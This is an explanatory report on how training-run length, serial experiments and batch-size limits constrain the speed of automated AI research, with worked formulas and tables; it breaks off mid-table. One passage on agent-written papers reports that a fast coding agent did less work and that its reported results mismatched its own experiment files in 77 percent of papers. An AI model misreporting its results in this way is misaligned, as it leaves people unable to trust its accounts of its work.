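# Training Time and Serial Experiments as Limits on the Speed of Automated AI Research

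## How time, compute and labour limit AI research differently

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to develop further AI systems. Large AI companies already do this in part, using AI agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a command line. According to the *Technical primer* published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2026, these agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test ideas, though people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Automation may already have sped up progress. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's benchmark scores recently rose as much in one year as they used to in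 two.

Software is easy to copy, so the number of automated researchers could become very large. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that the chips used to train a leading model could afterwards run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and many millions within a few years. Even a laboratory with a million AI researchers that never tired would still have to wait for models to train and experiments to finish.

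Automated researchers would mostly be waiting for experiments. They can seldom tell by reasoning alone whether a change to the training method will improve a large model, so they have to train a model with the change and measure it. That takes minutes to months, and some experiments cannot start until earlier ones have finished. How much this slows research depends on what share of the work is waiting and whether researchers can find ways to wait less.

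### Training and the research cycle

A language model's training starts with pretraining, a long phase in which the model learns to predict text, mostly from the internet, word by word, and picks up grammar and some ability to reason. During post-training, which follows, developers fit the model to a role, such as a helpful assistant, or sharpen particular skills. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring rule rewards the outcome, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* compares the environments where the model practises to video games in which it collects points.

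Researchers try to improve all of this in research cycles, each of which is one round of having an idea, coding it, running it, testing the result and deciding what to do next. Suppose a team suspects that a model might learn faster with its training data in a different order. Someone works out the idea and writes the code. The team trains a small model for a day to catch mistakes and see whether the effect shows up at all, then trains a larger one for four days. It tests the larger model, compares it with one trained in the usual order, and decides whether to adopt, alter or drop the change. The durations are round numbers for illustration.

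| Step | Days today | With researchers 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | 1 | 14 minutes |
| Code | 2 | 29 minutes |
| Small run | 1 | 1 day |
| Larger run | 4 | 4 days |
| Testing and analysis | 1 | 14 minutes |
| Decision | 1 | 14 minutes |
| Whole cycle | 10 | 5 days and 72 minutes |

The table slightly overstates how much testing can be sped up, since part of that day is also machine time, when the new model works through the test questions.

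Measurements of real agents show roughly the same imbalance. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three commercial coding agents produce 117 computer science papers from start to finish and recorded the wall-clock time of each stage, which is the elapsed time regardless of how many machines were running. All three agents spent most of their time on experiments. That stage includes writing the experiment code, so it overstates how long the agents spent just waiting for results. The fastest agent, Kimi Code, took 4.1 hours in total, compared with 13.0 for Claude Code, but it saved time partly by doing less of the work. In 77 percent of its papers, the reported results did not match the files its experiments had produced.

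Model speed matters more when experiments are short. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), an agent revised software for simulated social dilemmas, and each batch of simulations took only 15 to 30 seconds. The agent's reading, planning and editing took 25.6 of the project's 62.2 hours. Most of the rest went to a second language model, which wrote the strategies for the simulations. Faster models would have sped up nearly all of this project, whereas they would have no effect on half of the ten-day cycle above.

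### Labour, compute and time

Labour is how much thinking a laboratory can do, and it has grown quickly. The average OpenAI researcher now directs agents whose daily output equals nearly six eight-hour working days, up from about half a working day at the start of 2026, according to a letter from AISI's leadership to the British prime minister, reported by Inc. Russia. Those figures measure the work put in and give little indication of its results. Large numbers of AI researchers are also hard to coordinate, as in human organisations. The economist Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a million AI researchers are useful only as far as they make plans that do not repeat one another, learn from each other's results and fit their work together.

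Compute limits how many experiments a laboratory can run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes three uses of chips: training models, running experiments, and running the automated researchers themselves. These uses compete when the stock of chips is fixed. A laboratory that switched on a million AI researchers might have too few chips left for the experiments they proposed.

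Time here means serial latency, which is how long a chain of dependent experiments takes. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 chips, and each experiment occupies 100 of them for five days. The laboratory can run ten experiments at once and finish an average of two per day. Buying another 1,000 chips doubles its throughput, the number of experiments finished per day, to four, but each experiment still takes five days. If a question takes four experiments in a row to answer, because the team can design each one only after seeing the previous result, the answer takes twenty days with either 1,000 or 2,000 chips.

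The laboratory could put 200 chips on a single run to finish it sooner, but this works only up to a point, because each update to the model starts from the state that the previous update left. Trammell calls this property of experiments "serial depth". He argues that more chips add parallel streams of experiments, while only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each stream.

A research project can take weeks even when a large cluster could supply all its compute in hours. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that looked for better neural network designs, keeping each change that worked and building the next one on top of it. The project used about 150 jobs and 2,400 GPU-hours (GPUs are the chips laboratories use to train models). A cluster of 1,000 GPUs supplies that much compute in under two and a half hours, but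 the project took about ten weeks. Some of that time was probably spent queueing, because the agent shared its cluster with other users, though the totals do not separate queueing from thinking and running jobs. Even without queueing, more chips could not have cut the project to an afternoon, because the agent had to find out whether each change worked before building on it.

People in the field often use "compute" to mean both the supply of chips and the time experiments take to run. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers described a company that replaces each employee with 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in labour. Most of the five named the run time of experiments as the main remaining constraint. One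 said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips. The summary classes both constraints as compute, but more chips would clear the backlog without shortening the run time.

### Amdahl's law

A formula from computer engineering puts a number on the cost of waiting. It takes its name from the computer architect Gene Amdahl:

speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f) / s)

Here f is the share of the original cycle that does not speed up, and s is the factor by which the rest gets faster. If the original cycle takes one unit of time, the new one takes f + (1 − f)/s, and the overall speed-up is the old length divided by the new.

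In the ten-day cycle, runs take five days, so f is 0.5. With labour 100 times faster, the new length is 0.5 + 0.005 = 0.505 of the old one, and the speed-up is 1/0.505, or 1.98. Making labour a million times faster would bring it close to 2 but never beyond, because the five days of runs remain. In general the ceiling is 1/f:

| Share that stays slow (f) | Labour 10 times faster | Labour 100 times faster | Ceiling |
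|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

Past a certain point, then, knowing f matters far more than knowing how capable the automated researchers will become. *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* applies the law to science as a whole: if reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5 percent of a project, doing both 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5 percent.

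Amdahl's Law assumes that faster researchers go through the same steps, with the same runs, as slower ones, but they need not. Researchers who choose their experiments very well can make up for some of the time each experiment takes. *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction* concedes this but argues that the slowest step can still hold back the whole process.

### Three ways to beat the bound

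A laboratory can shorten the runs by using faster chips or training methods that reach the same result with less computation. If the five days of runs in the example fell to two and a half, the cycle with fast labour would last 2.55 days, and the speed-up over the original ten-day cycle would be 3.9 instead of 1.98.

A team with more chips can also run more experiments at once. In a parallel sweep, it trains many variants at the same time and keeps the best. Ten variants need ten times the chips but finish in the same five days, so each cycle yields more. A sweep can replace a chain of experiments only if the team can specify all the variants before seeing any results. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory that wants to raise its productivity. Adding any number of today's engineers would not double productivity in ten minutes, because improvements take several rounds of finding, building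 and testing. Trying everything at once can't replace those rounds, because there are too many possibilities. Even if each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models.

The remaining way to speed up research is to need fewer runs. Suppose a result used to take four ten-day cycles, and better choices reduce that to two. With fast labour, the two cycles together take about ten days instead of forty, again a speed-up of nearly four. Some GPU time does seem to be wasted. *ComputeWise* (2026) measured how AI research agents used GPU time across 148 runs, and found that 52 percent went to work needed for the answer, 22 percent went to unnecessary work, and 26 percent was idle. But the experiment used a simulated GPU, and its nine tasks were ones on which waste had persisted after simple remedies. Even on those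 tasks, removing all the waste would have cut GPU time by only 48 percent. Larger savings would have to come from choosing better questions, which is harder to measure.

### What each side expects

Some analysts expect experiments to limit the speed of automated AI research, as they do in laboratory science. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) gives the example of drug development, where clinical trials would still take years even if an AI agent designed the perfect drug in seconds. Economic evidence gives this view some support. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labour can substitute for compute. In the version of its model that accounts for experiments growing along with frontier models, labour can hardly substitute for compute at all, so adding researchers without adding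 compute would contribute very little. According to the paper, the limit would be looser if small experiments were a good enough guide to large ones. The estimate covers only the amount of compute, so it doesn't show how long a sequence of experiments would take in a laboratory with plenty of it.

The opposing view is that AI research differs from medicine because a better training method can reduce the compute needed for the next training run, whereas a better drug does not shorten the next clinical trial. The same chips can therefore get through more experiments as research advances. Forethought adds that abundant AI labour could remove bugs before a run starts, watch every run and stop it once the result is clear, and compare each result with all earlier ones. Research could also move towards work that needs little training, such as improving prompts or scaffolding, the software around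 a model that lets it use tools and chain steps together. These changes would lower f or the number of cycles without eliminating the wait, and the dispute is over the size of the reduction.

The five researchers in Forethought's interviews disagreed on this. One thought the 900-fold increase in labour would make a major project go 50 percent faster, while another expected a tenfold speed-up. By Amdahl's formula, the first answer implies that about two-thirds of a project would stay as slow as before, and the second implies a tenth or less. They also disagreed widely about remedies. One thought that running experiments at smaller scale wherever possible would save 5 percent, and another thought it would make the experimental work ten times faster. Their estimates for the overall pace of AI progress ranged from about 2 to 20 times today's. These interviews are limited evidence, because the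 five people came from the interviewers' own networks and answered in early 2024, before agents did much research.

Better figures would have to come from the companies. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that frontier laboratories do not systematically report how much computing power they give to AI-directed experiments, or how much of their models' improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. Without these reports, outsiders cannot calculate f for a frontier laboratory and have to estimate it from the parts of the cycle they can observe, especially the length of training runs.

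## Frontier training runs: how long they last and why

A frontier run is a full-scale training run meant to produce one of the most capable models of its time. The largest language-model runs of 2023 to 2025 whose length is known took about three months each. During a run, a laboratory can continue its research by using its other chips for smaller experiments. But some improvements, such as a new network design, have to be in place when training starts, so those found during a run reach a finished model, and any AI agents that run on it, only at the end of the next frontier run.

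### Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3

In 2024, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek published detailed accounts of large training runs. Newer models have since surpassed theirs, but the accounts show how the time in a training run is spent.

Meta trained Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, lists the training time as 89 days. Computation took up most of that time. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), training took 3.8 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, and each chip performed about 400 trillion per second. At that speed, 16,384 chips would need 67 days of uninterrupted work. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) cites 30.84 million GPU-hours, which comes to 78 days on the same number of chips. One training stage used only 8,192 chips, which probably accounts for some of the remaining days.

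Breakdowns were frequent in Meta's run but took up little of its time. During one 54-day stretch, the job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, and the other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. All the chips work on the same model in step, so a single failed chip can force the whole job to restart. Meta saved the model's state regularly and automated nearly all the restarts, and its staff had to do significant work by hand only three times. Over 90 percent of the elapsed time went to useful training, so even perfect hardware would have shortened the run by less than nine days. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance's training system later lost only 3 percent of the time over three months on 9,600 chips, despite tens of thousands of failures.

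DeepSeek used an eighth as many chips as Meta and finished in about a month less time. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a less powerful version of the H100. The cluster took 3.7 days to process each trillion tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), so pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took 55 days. Teaching the model to handle longer documents took the equivalent of another 2.4 days on the whole cluster, and post-training took less than three hours. DeepSeek never had to return to an earlier saved state and repeat work.

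The difference came from the amount of computation. DeepSeek's model activates only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and the company reported using 2.79 million GPU-hours in total, about an eleventh of Llama's total. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* notes that some people doubt DeepSeek's numbers.

In both cases, the run's length was roughly the amount of computation divided by the number of chips times the speed of each. Developers choose the amount of computation and, within their budgets, the number of chips. On 16,384 chips of the same kind, working just as efficiently, DeepSeek's pretraining would have taken a week. But chips lose efficiency as a developer adds more of them to one run, and beyond a point called the critical batch size, most of the extra computation is wasted.

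### Run lengths since 2020

Epoch's table of training times covers models from 2010 to July 2025, and some of its durations are estimates. These are some of the language models in it:

| Model | Published | Training compute (GPT-3 = 1) | Days of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 1 | 15 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 8 | 64 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 68 | 95 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 161 | 100 |
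| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 123 | 89 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 1,129 | 90 |
| EXAONE 4.0 | July 2025 | 9 | 133 |

Epoch AI estimates that the training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 per year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 1.3 to 1.5. The estimate is based on 38 models, each among the five largest by training compute when it came out.

Most of the growth in training time in the table came before GPT-4. Grok 3 appeared almost two years after GPT-4, and if training time had grown 1.4 times a year over that period, it would have trained for about six months. It trained for 90 days, slightly less than GPT-4, although xAI used about 17 times as much compute. The extra compute must have come from more chips, faster chips or better use of them. A few models don't disprove a trend fitted to 38, but they suggest that the length of the largest training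 runs levelled off for a while.

A training run can be long simply because the cluster is small, and some of the longest runs belong to developers with little compute. LG's EXAONE 4.0 took 50% longer to train than Grok 3, with less than a hundredth of the compute. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of models far from the frontier. Pretraining took 36 days for the 2-billion-parameter model and 49 days for the 7-billion one, and the developers expected the 40-billion one to take about 215 days.

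### The longest run worth doing

A developer could train a model for years, and it would keep improving for at least part of that time. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) explains why this would be a poor use of money. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed deadline. Starting later leaves fewer days for training but lets the developer use better chips and training methods, which the paper assumes are fixed once the run begins.

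Effective compute measures the result. It is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so that better methods count as more compute. If chips and methods together improve at a rate g per year, a run that starts at time S and ends at the deadline T collects

E = C · e^(gS) · (T − S)

where C is a constant that depends on the budget. The exponential term grows as the developer waits, and the term T − S shrinks. To find the best starting date, differentiate with respect to S:

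dE/dS = C · e^(gS) · [g(T − S) − 1]

This equals zero when T − S = 1/g, so the best run lasts 1/g years. The same result follows from considering a one-day delay. Delaying a 100-day run by one day cuts the training time by 1 percent. The developer gains by waiting if chips and methods improve by more than 1 percent a day, and should already have started if they improve by less.

Epoch's current estimates are that algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, while the computing power that a dollar buys grows 1.35 times. These are yearly multiples, so the formula needs their natural logarithms:

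g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.10 + 0.30 = 1.40

The best run length is therefore 1/1.40 = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch's interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months because the rates are uncertain. The 2022 article arrived at 1.2 years using the same method with a slower rate of algorithmic progress, taken from image recognition. It warned that the true rate for language models might be higher.

A developer that expects a bigger budget next year has another reason to wait before starting a run, which cuts the best length to 6.5 months at the 2022 rates. This reason disappears if the developer can add newly bought chips to a run already under way. Epoch believes this is possible with some engineering effort, so its main estimate leaves out budget growth. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a version of the calculation in which developers can add new chips partway through a run but the training method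 stays fixed. At the 2022 rates, the best length is then 10.2 months.

By the formula, a 90-day run that ends on the same deadline as the optimal 8.6-month run still gets about two-thirds of the maximum effective compute. If the laboratory already owns the chips, it can also use them for something else during the five and a half months before the shorter run starts. This may help explain why actual frontier runs have been so much shorter than 8.6 months.

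### Run length under faster progress

Successful automated research would raise g. The table below applies Epoch's formula to faster software progress, with hardware progress held at 1.35 times a year. Epoch did not do this calculation. "Twice today's" means that one year brings as much algorithmic progress as two years do now, so efficiency grows 3 × 3 = 9 times a year.

| Pace of algorithmic progress | Efficiency gain per year | Best run length |
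|---|---|---|
| Today's | 3 times | 8.6 months |
| Twice today's | 9 times | 4.8 months |
| Five times today's | 243 times | 63 days |
| Ten times today's | about 59,000 times | 32 days |

At twice today's pace, a developer with a fixed deadline could train for 8.6 months, or wait nearly four months and train for 4.8. The shorter run has 56 percent as many days, but because it starts later, it uses methods 2.0 times as efficient and chips that give 1.1 times as much computing power per dollar. Multiplying the three numbers gives 1.23, so the shorter run has 23 percent more effective training compute.

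Developers who expect rapid improvements have good reason to train for less time, which weakens the idea that frontier runs set a fixed limit on the pace of AI progress. The best length for a run is the time in which chips and methods together improve by a factor of e, about 2.7, so it halves if progress becomes twice as fast. A developer can shorten a run without extra chips by doing less computation.

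However, a modest acceleration in algorithmic progress might not shorten frontier training runs. These runs last about 90 days, which is already far shorter than the calculated optimum, and algorithmic progress would have to reach about 3.4 times today's pace before the optimum fell below 90 days.

The formula also takes the pace of progress, g, as an input, so it cannot show whether automated researchers would reach ten times today's pace. If they need results from finished frontier models to make their next discoveries, waiting for those models would limit g. Models of an intelligence explosion that include a retraining delay account for this feedback directly.

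### Do developers choose run lengths this way?

The model in "The Longest Training Run" probably doesn't hold in practice, according to *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a LessWrong post that came out of a 2023 mentorship programme with Epoch researchers. The post rejects two of the model's assumptions. The model assumes that chips improve smoothly, but new generations arrive every one or two years, so a developer that delays a three-month run by a few weeks will usually end up with the same chips. The model also counts the full price of the chips as a cost of a single run, although the company can keep using them or rent them out afterwards. If developers could rent any number of chips for any period, the model implies that they should wait until just before the deadline and then rent an enormous cluster. They can't do this, partly because a single run can only make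 use of a limited number of chips.

The post then compares the model with data from 746 training runs in Epoch's datasets, 95 of which had enough information for most of the comparisons. On average, they used a type of GPU that was 2.5 years old and gave about half as much computing power per dollar as the best available. Developers who trained for longer did not use worse chips, although the trade-off in the model implies that they would. Longer runs also got more computation per dollar, even among the largest runs, which suggests that developers could often have gained by training for longer. Some of that pattern is automatic, because the post counts the hardware's whole purchase price as the cost of a run, however long the run lasts. Members of EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, said that hardware and software progress were too unpredictable for researchers to plan around.

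The post states more than 95 percent confidence that the model wrongly describes how developers have chosen run lengths, but it accepts most of the resulting upper limits as plausible. The longest run in the post's data lasted six months and exceeded only the tightest limit, which was 5.4 months and was calculated with growing budgets. Epoch's later table contains two longer runs, both of game-playing systems. OpenAI Five ran for 296 days and DreamerV3 for 272. Both exceed Epoch's central estimate of 8.6 months but fall within its interval.

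In a reply below the post, Epoch concedes part of the criticism. As Epoch understands it, developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing late. Epoch still defends a limit of roughly a year, as long as hardware and algorithms keep improving at their recent pace. Both sides treat the calculation as a ceiling rather than a good account of how companies decide.

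The objection about chip generations is also weaker than it was, because algorithms now contribute 1.10 of the 1.40 in g. Even with no hardware progress, the best run length rises only from 8.6 to 10.9 months, since a laboratory that bought its chips years ago still has a reason to wait for better algorithms.

That reason would disappear if developers could upgrade a run partway through. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *The longest training run* pointed out that developers regularly save the state of a partly trained model and could continue from it with newer chips or methods. The EleutherAI members claimed that OpenAI had changed hardware in the middle of training GPT-4, though they said this made the run longer. One commenter answered that a model designed for older chips may use new ones inefficiently, because new chips differ in memory and in the number formats they handle well.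 The commenter added that a change of method can do damage that further training doesn't repair.

How long automated research would have to wait for training runs therefore depends partly on what it discovers. A developer can add better data to a model that is already training, but a radically different network design requires starting again. If most discoveries could be applied to an existing model, a laboratory could keep improving that model for a long time without a new frontier run.

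### What shorter runs cost

Much of the growth in training compute has come from longer runs. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used for the largest models has grown about 4.2 times a year since 2018. The number of chips per run grew 1.69 times a year, training time 1.53 times, and the speed of each chip 1.41 times. Because these factors multiply, Epoch compares their logarithms, and training time accounts for about a third of the total. The product of the three is about 3.6 rather than 4.2, mainly because some models lack data on one or more of them. Another Epoch estimate, which covers fewer models and a later period, puts growth in training time slightly lower, at 1.4 times a year.

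This contribution cannot continue indefinitely. Epoch expects training times to reach the calculated limit around May 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. That central date would require frontier runs to last about seven months by October 2026, which looks too long given the runs of 2023 to 2025. But if run lengths stay level, the other two factors would raise compute by only 2.4 times a year. To make up the difference, developers would have to increase the number of chips per run by 2.6 times a year instead of 1.7. Epoch suggests they could build clusters faster or spread one run across several clusters.

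Shortening the runs would take still more chips. A laboratory that went from 90 days to 32 would need 2.8 times as many to do the same amount of computation. If it used only the chips it already had, the shorter run would have 36 percent of the longer run's compute, and better methods would have to make up the difference. They would do so easily if algorithmic progress were ten times as fast as it is today. If the expected improvements did not arrive, the shorter run would produce a weaker model than the longer one.

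## How far more chips and faster chips can shorten one run

With three times as many chips, a 90-day run would ideally take 30 days. How close a laboratory can get to this depends on how the work divides. Training is a long series of optimizer steps. In each step, the chips process one batch of data, calculate how a small change to every parameter would affect the model's errors (this set of numbers is the gradient), and update the parameters accordingly. The next step starts from the updated parameters, so two steps can't run at the same time. This gives

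wall-clock time = number of optimizer steps × time per step

Extra chips can process a bigger batch in each step, so the model needs fewer steps. They can also split the work of each step more finely, which shortens the step.

### Bigger batches and fewer steps

A batch is a sample of the training data, so its gradient is only an estimate of the gradient over all the data. When the batch is small, the estimate is noisy, and the optimizer has to make small changes to the parameters. Doubling a small batch lets each step make almost twice as much progress. When the batch is very large, the estimate is nearly exact, and doubling the batch again doubles the computation per step for almost no gain.

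McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, showed how to predict where the gains fade. They used a quantity called the gradient noise scale. In its simplest form, it is the variance of the gradient between individual examples, added up over all parameters and divided by the squared size of the average gradient. With a noise scale of N, one step on a batch of size B achieves

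1 / (1 + N/B)

of the improvement that an exact gradient would give. A batch as large as the noise scale achieves half of it, and a batch nine times larger achieves 90 percent.

Over a whole run, this leads to a trade-off between time and compute:

(S/Smin − 1)(E/Emin − 1) = 1

S is the number of steps the model needs to reach a given level of performance, and E is the number of examples it processes on the way, which is roughly proportional to compute. Smin is the fewest steps that could suffice at any batch size, and Emin is the fewest examples. The critical batch size is Emin/Smin. A run at that batch size takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum compute.

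Suppose a laboratory trains at the critical batch size and wants to cut the run from 2 Smin steps to 1.25 Smin. The first bracket falls to 0.25, so the second has to rise to 4, which means E = 5 Emin. The run now takes 37.5% fewer steps but uses 2.5 times as much compute. Each batch is four times as large, so the laboratory needs four times as many chips to keep each step as short as before. A 90-day run would then take about 56 days.

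| Batch size (critical = 1) | Steps (minimum = 1) | Compute (minimum = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |

Below the critical batch size, adding chips shortens a run with relatively little extra compute. Going from the first row to the second takes five times as many chips, but it cuts the number of steps by a factor of 3.7 and raises compute by only 36 percent.

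McCandlish and colleagues concede that their derivation makes many unfounded assumptions, so the evidence for the formula comes mostly from their experiments. They trained models for image recognition, language and games at many batch sizes, and most results fitted the trade-off closely. The noise scale predicted the critical batch size to within about a factor of ten. That precision is useful because the critical batch size varied from 20 images for a simple image model to at least several million observations for the video game Dota 2.

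### Critical batch size in larger runs

The critical batch size typically grows by a factor of ten or more during a run. As the model improves, the average gradient shrinks while the noise stays about the same, so the optimizer needs more examples to find the right direction. A developer can therefore start with small batches and enlarge them later. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, did this with OLMo 1B, a small open language model. Their run reached a slightly better result than the original in 43 percent fewer steps.

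Larger runs also have larger critical batch sizes, apparently because they use more data. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained language models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and varied model size and data separately. They defined the critical batch size as the largest batch size that needs at most 20 percent more steps than perfect scaling would. A tenfold increase in model size raised the critical batch size by only about 22 percent when the amount of data was fixed, while adding data to a fixed model raised it substantially. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a different formula.

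*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) states the law from Zhang and colleagues in tokens. For a run on D tokens, the critical batch size is

22.91 × D^0.47

The exponent is below 1, so the critical batch size grows more slowly than the dataset. With 100 times the data, the critical batch size is 8.7 times as large, and a run at that batch size takes 11.5 times as many steps. A laboratory that trains on more data therefore needs more sequential steps, however many chips it has, and must make each step faster to finish in the same time.

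For the 14.8 trillion tokens of DeepSeek-V3, the formula gives a critical batch size of about 35 million tokens and a run of about 420,000 steps. This extrapolates the formula to hundreds of times more data than the experiments used.

Better training methods may also raise the critical batch size. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) trained models on 10.4 billion tokens with batches of 256,000 to 2 million tokens. The best achievable loss, a measure of prediction error, hardly changed with batch size, so even the largest batch was below the critical size. The formula above gives a critical size of about 1.2 million tokens, but the two works define it differently, so this is only weak evidence that the newer method allows larger batches. If automated researchers found an optimizer that worked well with much larger batches, more chips could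 shorten runs much further.

### Dividing one step among many chips

The other way to use extra chips is to make each step faster by dividing it among more of them. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) describes the ways to do this. Large runs combine these methods, all of which require the chips to exchange data.

In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. Before each update, the groups have to add up their gradients, which requires each group to receive about two numbers per parameter. For the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, that is about 810 billion numbers per step. This amount stays the same even when each group's share of the batch gets smaller.

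Tensor parallelism splits the model's weight matrices, the large tables of parameters used in most of the calculation, across several chips. Each chip then has only part of every result, so the chips must combine their partial results in every layer, on the way forward through the network and again on the way back. The total traffic between chips grows with the number of chips that share a matrix.

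Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips. This needs little communication, but the later layers have to wait for the earlier ones. To keep all the chips busy, developers cut the batch into microbatches that pass through the layers one after another. With p groups of layers and m microbatches, a simple schedule leaves each chip idle for

(p − 1) / (p − 1 + m)

of the time. With 8 groups and 8 microbatches, that is 47 percent, and with 56 microbatches it is 11 percent. A schedule from 2024 can remove the idle time if there are at least 2p − 1 microbatches. Models such as DeepSeek-V3, which send each token to a few specialised parts called experts, allow a fourth method, with different experts on different chips.

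Dividing the work more finely also makes each chip less efficient. An H100 calculates much faster than it fetches data from its memory. At 8-bit precision, it can stay busy only if the matrices it multiplies have at least about 900 rows and columns. With smaller matrices, it spends part of its time waiting for its own memory, and it also spends more time waiting for other chips.

### The latency wall

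Erdil and Schneider-Joseph combined these factors in a model and calculated how large a run could be if it had to finish in three months. They found that with H100s, utilisation (the share of the chips' arithmetic capacity that training uses) starts to fall at about 2 × 10^28 operations, roughly 500 times the compute of Llama 3 405B. Beyond that point, more chips still allow larger runs, but each chip contributes less.

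Extra chips stop helping once a training run reaches about 2 × 10^31 operations, a limit Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call the latency wall. Even a tiny matrix multiplication takes a few microseconds, and so does sending its result to another chip. They estimate the total at 9 microseconds. Each block of layers in their simplified network needs four multiplications in sequence, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, so a network of 100 blocks needs at least 4 × 100 × 9 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds, per step. A model at the latency wall needs so much data that training takes about 2.2 billion steps, which fill the whole three months at 3.6 milliseconds each.

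The paper fixes a run's length and solves for its size. The same formulas give the shortest possible run of a given size, though the paper does not calculate it. In both limits, the maximum compute grows with the square of the run's length, so the shortest possible run with 100 times the compute takes ten times as long.

| Run | Operations | Shortest run at good utilisation | Shortest run with unlimited chips |
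|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4 days | 3 hours |
| Grok 3 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 12 days | 9 hours |
| Where utilisation starts to fall | 2 × 10^28 | 90 days | 3 days |
| Latency wall | 2 × 10^31 | 8 years | 90 days |

These times could easily be wrong by a factor of three, and perhaps by ten, because the paper's estimates of compute are accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude. They also assume H100s and batches of 4 million tokens. Even so, they suggest that Llama 3 took months because of how many chips Meta used, and that the chain of steps was far from limiting the run. To finish in four days, Meta would have needed about 280,000 H100s instead of 16,384. Clusters of that size now exist. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has 550,000 chips, all newer than the H100, according to *MLPerf Training v6.1*, an article on the German hardware news site Hardwareluxx.

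Runs become harder to shorten as they get larger. If training compute keeps growing 4.2 times a year, as Epoch AI estimates, runs will grow from the size of Grok 3's in early 2025 to 2 × 10^28 operations around the end of 2027. On H100s, a run that large would have to last at least three months to avoid wasting much of the chips' capacity. Runs would reach this limit later on newer chips with faster connections.

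Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also calculated what would raise the limit. The table shows the largest three-month run at good utilisation under different assumptions. NVLink is NVIDIA's fast connection between chips. In their baseline, it links only the eight chips in one server.

| Change | Operations |
|---|---|
| None (H100s as sold) | 2 × 10^28 |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10^29 |
| NVLink speed between all chips | 4 × 10^29 |
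| Shorter delays and NVLink speed together | 5 × 10^31 |
| Critical batch size grows faster with compute | 3 × 10^33 |

The last row matters most and is the least certain. In the baseline, the critical batch size grows with the 1/6 power of training compute. The optimistic case uses an exponent of 0.33, which DeepSeek reported in 2024 for an earlier family of models. The law from Zhang and colleagues implies an exponent of about 0.24 if developers increase model size and data in proportion. Changing the model's shape could also help. A network with half as many layers, each twice as wide, would have half as many sequential operations, but the paper found little research on how much this would reduce performance.

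Money may run out before any of these limits applies. At September 2024 rental prices, a run of 10^30 operations on H100s would have cost more than a trillion dollars.

### What benchmark tests show

MLPerf Training is a set of public tests in which companies train the same models to the same quality and report how long training takes. MLCommons (2026), the industry group that runs them, added a test based on DeepSeek-V3 in June 2026. The test covers only a tiny part of the model's full training. The fastest entry in June used fewer than 300 chip-hours, while DeepSeek reported 2.79 million for the whole model, on slower chips.

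The table combines times from the November article with June times from Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.0*. Hardwareluxx gives the June times in seconds, but NVIDIA lists the fastest as 2.02 minutes, so the unit must be minutes. GB200 and GB300 are successive NVIDIA chips.

| Chips | GB200, June (minutes) | GB300, June (minutes) | GB300, November (minutes) |
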